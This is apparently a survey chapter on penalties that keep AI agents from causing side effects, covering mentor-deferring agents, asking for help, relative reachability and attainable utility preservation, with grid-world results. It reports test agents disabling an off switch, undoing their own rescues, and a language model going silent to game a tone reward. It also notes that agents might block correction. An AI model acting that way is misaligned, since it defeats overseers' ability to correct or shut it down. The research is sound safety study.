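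An event, for this purpose, is any condition on the history so far and the next action that a program can check within set limits of time and memory. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is that, for any such event,

*probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)*

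Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and *c* is a positive constant that depends on the event. The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime and approaches 1 as β does. Nobody has to name the event or know how to describe it.

Suppose a vase has never broken. The proof relies on the agent's collection including a model that matches the true one exactly, except that all rewards are zero for ever once the vase breaks. Both models make the same predictions while the vase is whole, so no evidence from that period can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent consults the model with zero rewards, and breaking the vase has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or hands over to the mentor if all its options have a worst case of zero.

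The constant *c* is the initial probability of the twin divided by that of the true model. Suppose the true model starts with probability 0.01 and the twin is a thousand times less probable. Then 1 − β can be at most one ten-millionth for 99% assurance, and at 95% pessimism the formula gives no assurance. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make *w* much larger, but a designer would still have to guess *c* for events that nobody has thought of.

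The theorem also assumes that the agent's collection of models includes the true world, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so that only imagined disasters have a reward of zero. It does not assume that the agent ever sees the same state twice. If the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. Computing the probabilities is infeasible for any rich collection of models, so the agent remains an idealisation.

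Another example shows that the agent can outdo its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem only concerns who takes the final step. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably not make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor usually makes it, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close.

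### Unprecedented events and unlisted changes

An agent that follows precedent avoids causing unprecedented events by default, just as an agent with an effect whitelist avoids making unlisted changes, even those that nobody foresaw. People can also extend what either agent may do by demonstrating it. If the mentor in the five-change room has only opened the door and mended the lamp, those two changes have a precedent and the others do not.

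A whitelist entry connects two categories of object, whereas an event can be any checkable condition on the agent's whole history. So wiping the disk can be an unprecedented event even if the robot has no category for empty disks, as long as some program could recognise the wiping from the robot's actions and observations.

This breadth creates a difficulty because every event is unprecedented under some description, such as opening this door at this exact second. The agent can still act, because the theorem protects an event only if its twin world is probable enough to be among the models that the agent consults. If the agent gives simpler models more probability, as is usual in this kind of theory, the protected events are the ones with short descriptions. Nobody chooses which events count as simple in the way that a designer chooses a whitelist's categories.

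Accidents can also set precedents. Once any vase has broken, "a vase breaks" has a precedent, even if everyone regretted it, and the theorem does not protect against a second breakage under that description. Someone compiling a whitelist can leave accidents out. Both designs forbid a harmless novelty until a person introduces it.

An alternative that might seem simpler is to keep the agent close to a prediction of what trusted people would do. Developers do something like this when they train a language model for reward and penalise it for departing from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen and colleagues proved that this gives little protection after an unprecedented event if the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor assigns enough probability to people behaving quite differently after something new happens that the agent can wait for a new event and then switch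 to maximising reward with little penalty. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

A milder version of this appeared in an experiment. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Under a limit on its total departure from the base model, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward.

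Their alternative is a more pessimistic predictor, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the person would never do something, the predictor very likely gives it a probability of zero. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent can ask for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this predictor, even approximately. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a newer agent. Its total shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than time, and its own policy does not trigger a given simple event until a mentor has triggered it. A computable approximation of that agent is still future work.

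### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian world-models because they are so hard to compute. Their agent only has to judge how close its present situation is to earlier ones in which it asked a mentor. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, including a broken vase. Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives the probability of avoiding it for all *T* steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own.

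Their central assumption is local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the mentor's by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

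Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. But the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both approach zero as *T* grows. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the situations must not be too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated a pattern the class can fit.

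The algorithm that achieves this chooses an action by picking a candidate policy at random, according to weights. It also asks the mentor what to do at random times and adjusts the weights based on the answers. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks again. Mistakes are therefore rare, and those that remain happen close to a situation where the action was right. The check resembles Turner's whitelist in a latent space, except that a large distance leads to a question instead of a penalty.

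An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. The paper gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning, and it can't try both. Some earlier theories measured an agent's performance only from the state it had reached, so an agent stuck in the bad state counted as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and chooses its own actions. Under similar assumptions to the earlier result, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step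 and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero.

The mentor still has to answer many questions. If a situation takes *n* numbers to describe, the bound on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number considerably, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. If the detector is imperfect, the agent could mistake a new situation for a familiar one and act without asking.

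## The case for relative reachability: charging for lost options

An agent with a relative reachability penalty works out which states of the world it could still bring about, and is penalized when its actions make some of them unreachable. Unlike an agent that asks permission or copies a mentor, it doesn't need people to answer it. Krakovna and colleagues introduced the measure in 2018. In a 2019 revision, they tested it against a simpler penalty and against AUP, which builds on relative reachability.

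### Losing the way back

The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* is a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent could get from *x* to *y* if it tried:

*R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ*

Here *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the state, and *γ* is a discount factor. With *γ* at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If *γ* is 1, distance doesn't matter, and *R* is the agent's best chance of ever reaching the state. When every action has only one possible outcome, this undiscounted reachability is either 1 or 0.

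Older methods protect the reachability of one state, usually the one in which the agent started. As a penalty, this gives

*unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)*

In the room with five changes, painting the tile carries no penalty without discounting, because the robot can paint it red again. Breaking the vase carries the maximum penalty of 1, because no action leads back to the untouched room. If the robot then wipes the disk, the room's state changes from 10000 to 11000, but the penalty relative to the untouched room is still 1. Similarly, breaking one vase on a shelf of a hundred carries the same penalty as breaking them all. A robot whose task requires a single irreversible change therefore has no reason to avoid others.

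### Counting every state

Relative reachability compares the agent's access to all states, including the baseline:

*penalty = (1/|S|) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)*

For each state, the agent takes the reachability that state would have had from the baseline and subtracts its reachability now. It then averages these losses over all *|S|* states, counting any gain as zero.

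The robot can reach all 32 states from the untouched room. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the 16 in which the vase is broken. It has lost access to 16 of the 32 states, so the penalty is 0.5. The other scores are calculated the same way, without discounting and with the untouched room as the baseline.

| Change | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
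|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disk wiped | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tile painted blue | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Door opened | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp mended | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Wiping the disk, which the whitelist did not penalize, now carries the same penalty as breaking the vase, provided the state description includes the disk's contents. The robot can also mend the lamp without a penalty. However, it can paint the tile without one too, even though that defeats the purpose of the task, because the penalty depends only on whether the robot could reverse a change.

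With discounting, reversible changes incur a small penalty because undoing them takes time. At *γ* = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.49 each for the vase and the disk, and about 0.005 each for the tile, door and lamp.

A robot that breaks the vase and also wipes the disk can reach only 8 states, so its penalty rises to 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, but by less each time. On the shelf of a hundred vases, each break halves the number of states within reach, and after *k* breaks the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first break adds 0.5 to the penalty, the tenth adds about 0.001, and all ninety-nine after the first add less than 0.5 together. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, which could correct this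 but would require more human input.

It matters which states the agent loses, as well as how many. Suppose a room has two vases, and one would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The robot saves that vase and breaks the other. It can still reach two of the four states, the same number as from the baseline, so a penalty on the number of reachable states would be zero. The relative reachability penalty is 1/4, because the robot can no longer reach the state in which only the saved vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues use this difference to argue against simply preserving an agent's empowerment, a measure of how much control it has over its future states, because an agent could swap a vase for a dish of sushi and have as much control as before.

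### Sushi, a belt and a box

Krakovna's slide deck *Measuring side effects* (2019) lists four properties that a good measure of side effects should have. The measure should apply across tasks, penalize greater disruption more heavily, give the agent no reason to interfere with events it did not cause, and give it no reason to undo its own success. Three small grid worlds test the last three properties.

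The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and explored less and less over the first 9,000. Krakovna and colleagues tested each of the three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with each of three penalties (unreachability, relative reachability and AUP). They also varied the discounting and tried versions that penalise every difference from the baseline, including gains. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

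In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each action, and a hungry customer eats it when it reaches the end. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and AUP both made the robot take the sushi away, for a score of 0. This behavior is called interference, or clinginess. It happens because every state with sushi in it is out of reach once the customer has eaten, and the penalty counts that loss against the robot although the robot did not cause it. Both inaction baselines removed the interference, since the customer also eats in the imagined world where the robot does nothing. Unreachability passed with every baseline, but with the starting state it passed only because the robot cannot return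 to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect what the robot does.

In this version of the belt test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the robot took the vase off, collected the points and put it back to break. This is offsetting, as in the earlier example where the robot throws away the vase it has rescued. While the vase is intact, the robot is slightly further than the baseline from every state with a broken vase, and it is penalised for that distance at each remaining step. Without discounting, a robot penalised only for decreases in reachability has nothing to offset, because it can still break the vase at any time. Penalising all differences brings offsetting back, since an intact vase gives the robot options that the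 baseline lacks. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies to each action only once, when the robot takes it, and no version of the penalty led to offsetting.

**Box.** The third world is the box test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the short route pushes a box permanently into a corner. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines because even the careful route makes the exact starting state unreachable and so receives the full penalty of 1. The robot can push the box back from the safer position, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Relative reachability and AUP came close to the best possible score, because a box in the corner rules out far more states than a box the robot can still move.

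| Penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on a belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Unreachability | inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Unreachability | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted and for decreases alone | pass |
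| Relative reachability | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP | starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | inaction | pass | mixed for decreases alone, otherwise fail | pass |
| AUP | stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |

Relative reachability and AUP therefore pass all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passes them with the plain inaction baseline if the penalty counts only decreases in reachability.

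An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the belt test, so those two worlds mostly check that a penalty does not create new problems. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing a side effect that an ordinary agent causes. The tuning also favored the penalties. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function, which includes safety. A designer who could measure safety that well would have less need for a penalty. The failures are more informative than the successes, because a combination that fails at its best weight would also have failed at the other seven.

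### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline needs an addition before it can deal with delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks a few steps after the robot puts it on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues compare two simulated futures, one in which the robot takes its action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. For every state *s*, the agent computes

*rollout value = (1 − γ) × sum over k ≥ 0 of γᵏ × R(state after k idle steps; s)*

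The penalty then uses the drop in rollout value in place of the drop in reachability. Suppose *γ* in this formula is 0.9, reachability itself is undiscounted, and the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt. A state that requires a whole vase has a rollout value of 1 if the robot leaves the vase alone and 0.19 if it puts the vase on the belt, because it can then rescue the vase only during the first two steps. The loss is 0.81. If half of all states require a whole vase, the robot incurs a penalty of about 0.41 when it puts the vase down. The version that Turner and colleagues used for AUP compares the two futures at a single later step, so it does not count anything that happens after that step.

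### The off switch

Turner and colleagues designed a further test in which a switch ends the episode before the robot reaches its goal unless the robot disables the switch first. Krakovna and colleagues ran this test only with the starting-state and inaction baselines, because their way of simulating futures did not work in that world.

With the starting state as baseline, the robot left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and AUP both let the robot disable the switch if they penalised only decreases, probably because a robot that did nothing would be switched off and could reach nothing more, so a robot that stays on has lost nothing by comparison. When the penalties covered all differences, the extra options counted against the robot and it left the switch alone. The result depends on how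 the test represents shutdown. It did not recur in a different grid world where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place without ending the episode.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalising only decreases does. A robot that repairs a jammed lift can reach the upper floors again, and if every difference counts, it could be penalised as much for the repair as for jamming the lift. Penalising only decreases leaves such useful work unpenalised, but it also gave the robot no reason to let people turn it off.

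### What counts as the same state

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a general penalty because listing features, writing explicit prohibitions and repeatedly correcting the reward all take a lot of human effort. They accept that such methods can be enough for an agent in a narrow set of environments, but doubt that they will scale to complex and varied ones. They call Zhang and colleagues' feature-based method promising but not general. They also expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable than learning from human oversight, because it is hard to know how far an agent will generalise from the situations in which people corrected it. One commenter on Turner's post had a similar doubt about whitelists. Curing cancer changes life expectancy, and an agent has a reason to cancel out such long-term consequences unless the whitelist includes them. The commenter thought it would be hard to cover them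 all.

Relative reachability counts states, so it also depends on how a state is defined. Turner argued in the whitelisting post that the measure would fail in the real world if applied literally, even with unlimited computing power and a perfect simulator. Entropy increases, so nobody can return the universe to exactly the same configuration. If states were exact arrangements of particles, a robot that moved its arm would lose access to the states reachable from the baseline as completely as one that broke a vase. Turner added that Krakovna and colleagues did not propose this literal version.

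A coarser description avoids the difficulty, but the penalty then depends on which description the designer chooses. The room example has one state for a broken vase. If the designer instead distinguishes nine arrangements of shards, and the robot cannot turn one arrangement into another, breaking the same vase puts nine of the ten vase conditions out of reach, and the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

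An appendix to the 2019 paper gives the agent partial credit if it can reach a state similar to *s* but not *s* itself. The agent scores *e*^(−*δ*), where *δ* is the distance between *s* and the most similar state it can reach and stay in. If *δ* is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, this is the original definition. Otherwise, the score depends on how distance is defined. Suppose the robot has some glue. If a glued vase is at a distance of 0.5 from a whole one, the robot loses 0.39 of its access to each state with a whole vase when it breaks the vase. If the distance is 3, it loses 0.95. Someone has to decide how much a crack matters, which is the kind of judgement the general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

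Reversibility can be hard to judge even in software, where a computer can restore a file bit for bit. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tests what AI agents can reverse in files and databases, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. If an agent creates a database table, it can later delete the table and the database will look as it did before. But if a colleague has added a row to the table in the meantime, deleting it destroys the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. When one of them reviewed 148 of those ratings with an AI's help, only 75 came out the same. They do not treat this as a measure of accuracy, because some of the suggested ratings contained mistakes. Other differences came from assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders have seen the change.

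The penalty is also hard to compute, because the exact method needs the reachability of every state from every other. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. The room has 1,024 pairs, but a room with 20 two-valued features would have about 1.1 trillion. Krakovna and colleagues concede that the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds. They suggest computing it over a set of representative states, but someone or something would have to choose states that represent damage nobody has thought of.

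### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about lost options: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If the robot breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to do a future task that it does not yet know:

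*extra reward = β × D × sum over tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ*

Each future task is to reach one particular state. *F(i)* is the probability of task *i*, and all tasks are equally likely. *Vᵢ* is the reachability of the task's goal from the agent's current state. *D* is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* otherwise, as if the task had a 1 − *γ* chance of ending at each step. *β* sets how much future tasks count.

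This simple version makes the agent interfere. One example is a world with two states, food uneaten and food eaten, in which the food gets eaten unless the agent prevents it. According to the paper's calculation, the agent gains by preventing the meal unless the future task is far more likely to need eaten food than uneaten food (at least a hundred times more likely at *γ* = 0.99).

The remedy is a second, imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world this gives

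*Vᵢ = min(reachability from the current state, reachability from the baseline state)*

Suppose the future task requires an open door and an otherwise untouched room, and *γ* is 0.9. The imaginary robot needs one step from the untouched room, so *Vᵢ* can be at most 0.9. A robot that has already opened the door must wait and also gets 0.9, and one that has broken the vase gets 0. Because no state can score higher than the baseline, the agent can never increase its extra reward by departing from it. Krakovna and colleagues use this to prove that the agent has no incentive to interfere when outcomes are certain. In this case the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

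The proof does not cover chance events. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, the robot should not interfere when the visitor knocks it over, and should still avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. To do both, it would need to know what the visitor would have done on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random numbers to find out, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

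Their experiments used the sushi and box worlds again, a plain vase in the robot's path, and two puzzles in which the robot collects two or three coins and can trap boxes along the way. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
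| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the exact version with a baseline avoided every fault, and it ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate reachability could handle that puzzle, but it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. The tuning is more convincing than in the earlier paper because Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest *β* at which the agent still did its task, which a designer can do without a hidden safety score. For the network, doing the task meant earning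 at least 90% of the reward.

The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier advice about baselines. A robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break by default, so it has no reason to turn back. The inaction baseline compares the house with one whose door stayed shut, which gives the robot a reason to close the door. This is also offsetting, but a useful kind.

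Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The robot at the conveyor belt would earn points at every step while the vase is intact, so it would no longer gain by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the robot undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and a robot that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of steps along the way, which it may undo. They outline this only for tasks with a definite goal state.

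Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the idea of future tasks a firmer basis. Suppose the agent does not know the true goal, but at every step has a probability *p* of a person revealing it. Until then, its best policy is the one that maximises

*(1 − p) × expected reward now + p × expected ability to pursue the true goal*

with later steps discounted by (1 − *p*) × *γ*. The future-task method is roughly the special case in which every single state is equally likely to be the goal. On this account the weight on future options reflects how soon the designer expects to correct the agent, so it need not be an arbitrary number.

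The theorem assumes that the agent cannot affect when the correction comes, but Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can best pursue its present objective. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the options in all these formulas are the agent's own. If the robot locks the door with a code that only it knows, it can still reach all 32 states of the room, so its undiscounted penalty is zero even though nobody else can get in.

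## The case for attainable utility preservation: charging for changes in what can be achieved

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has an agent estimate how well it could pursue a set of other goals, and penalizes any action that changes one of those estimates. Turner and colleagues explain the idea with a factory robot. Its designers will probably get its reward wrong at first and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. Nobody knows in advance what the right reward is, but a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore tend to stay able to pursue the right one.

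### Computing the penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which describe other goals and serve only to compute the penalty. For each auxiliary reward *i*, the agent estimates a Q-value, written *Qᵢ(s, a)*. This is the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursued goal *i* as well as possible. It then compares each action with doing nothing:

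*penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary rewards i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|*

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the penalty is the same for a gain as for a loss of equal size. The comparison starts afresh at every step (the stepwise inaction baseline), so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

The size of this sum depends on arbitrary units, since multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten also multiplies the penalty by ten. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scale:

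*AUP reward = task reward − penalty weight × penalty / scale*

The scale is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, which works when all the auxiliary rewards are positive. A designer can instead use the penalty of some mild action as the scale. A later version of the formula averages over the auxiliary rewards.

The agent can learn the Q-values by trial and error while it learns its task, and Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges under the standard assumptions for Q-learning. The agent has to learn one set of Q-values per auxiliary reward, whereas relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation in which each auxiliary reward is given for being in one particular state.

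### Scores for the five-change room

Suppose the robot in the room has four auxiliary goals: a whole vase, a full disk, an open door and a working lamp. Each goal is worth 0.9 to the power of the number of steps the robot would need to achieve it. At the start, the vase and disk goals are worth 1 because they need no steps. The door and lamp goals are worth 0.9 because each is one step away. The penalty is the average change in the four goals' values.

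| Change | Worth of the affected goal if the robot does nothing | Worth after the change | Penalty | Penalty if only decreases count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disk wiped | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tile painted blue | no goal affected | no goal affected | 0 | 0 |
| Door opened | 0.9 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Lamp mended | 0.9 | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |

Wiping the disk incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase because one of the goals depends on the disk's contents. Painting the tile incurs no penalty because no goal concerns its colour. If a fifth goal were to have a red tile, the penalty for painting it would be only 0.02, because the robot could repaint the tile in one step and the goal's attainable value would fall only from 1 to 0.9.

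The robot gets a penalty of 0.025 for opening the door. It gets the same penalty for closing it, because that lowers the attainable value of the open-door goal from 1 to 0.9. A penalty on decreases alone would apply only when the robot closes the door.

### Random goals

A designer who picks these four goals has already thought about vases and disks, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Turner and colleagues therefore generate the auxiliary rewards by giving each state a random number between 0 and 1.

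The room shows why this can work. Suppose the discount factor is so close to 1 that delay hardly matters. The best way to pursue a random reward is then to go to whichever of the 32 states has the highest reward and stay there. There is an even chance that the vase is whole in that state, so breaking the vase makes about half of all random rewards harder to pursue. With five random rewards, the chance that breaking the vase affects none of them is 1 in 32. Painting the tile affects none of them, because the robot can always paint it back.

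However, breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of a random reward by only about 3% on average, because the highest of 32 random numbers averages 0.97 and the highest of the 16 that remain averages 0.94. The penalty weight has to be large enough for this difference to outweigh the time the robot saves by going through the vase.

### Why gains cost something too

Turner and colleagues penalize a robot for becoming more capable, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing the right goal. They do this because the designers must also remain able to correct the robot. A robot that avoids shutdown, as in the off-switch test, only gains abilities, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from doing so.

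*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes. The robot could then open the door and mend the lamp without penalty, but the penalty would also give it no reason to accept shutdown.

Even with gains included, a single-step comparison can miss most of the effect. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step it remains switched on. It has two steps to disable the off switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on for ever is worth 250 points, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250. But the agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, so the reward it can attain after doing nothing is almost as high, and the penalty is only 1 point. Comparing simulated futures, as with the vase on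 the belt, fixes this, but it requires a model of the world, which the basic version does not.

### Setting the weight

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) derives a penalty weight from the theorem about delayed correction, in which a person reveals the true goal with probability *p* at each step. In this setting, the weight is the odds of a correction, *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.11 when *p* = 0.1.

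The weight *p*/(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero as *p* does, so the formula implies that an agent should be less cautious the later it expects a correction. That makes sense, because an agent that nobody will ever correct has no later goal to keep its options open for. Turner infers the opposite, that the weight grows without limit as *p* approaches zero and that the agent should be more cautious the later it expects a correction. The derivation also doesn't determine which baseline to use or whether gains should count, choices that Turner describes as "more of an art than a science".

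A designer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This errs toward inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents, using the self-adjusting weight mentioned earlier.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses no penalty weight. It ranks four safety terms above the task in strict order, including obedience to commands and access to the off switch. The fourth is a version of the AUP penalty. The task reward only decides between actions that tie on all four. If the fourth term used the room's scores, no task reward could justify opening the door, with its penalty of 0.025, as long as doing nothing satisfied the other three terms.

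### Five small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one fault for the agent to avoid.

- **Options.** This is the box test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with a crate as the box.
- **Damage.** The agent can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction.** This is the off-switch test. The agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is an unfinished task.
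- **Offset.** This is the conveyor-belt test, in which the agent should not put the rescued vase back.
- **Interference.** The agent can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 point for the task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it committed the fault. The penalty used 30 random auxiliary rewards, a discount factor of 0.996 and a weight of 0.67. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, except the ordinary learner and the version of AUP without a model.

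| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
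| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline, discounting and a penalty on decreases alone. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all differences. The table therefore supports those two design choices, but provides little evidence on whether it is better to count goals or states.

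In the test by Turner and colleagues, the starting-state version disabled the off switch, but Krakovna and colleagues found that a robot with the same baseline left it alone. The weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300, and in Turner's test the starting-state version and the version without a model spared the switch only when the weight was above 1. With a weight that high, an agent never finishes a task that ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the penalty equals the whole scale, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus the weight, which is negative.

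Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour in the Options world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If they did not, it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled the unknown true goal.

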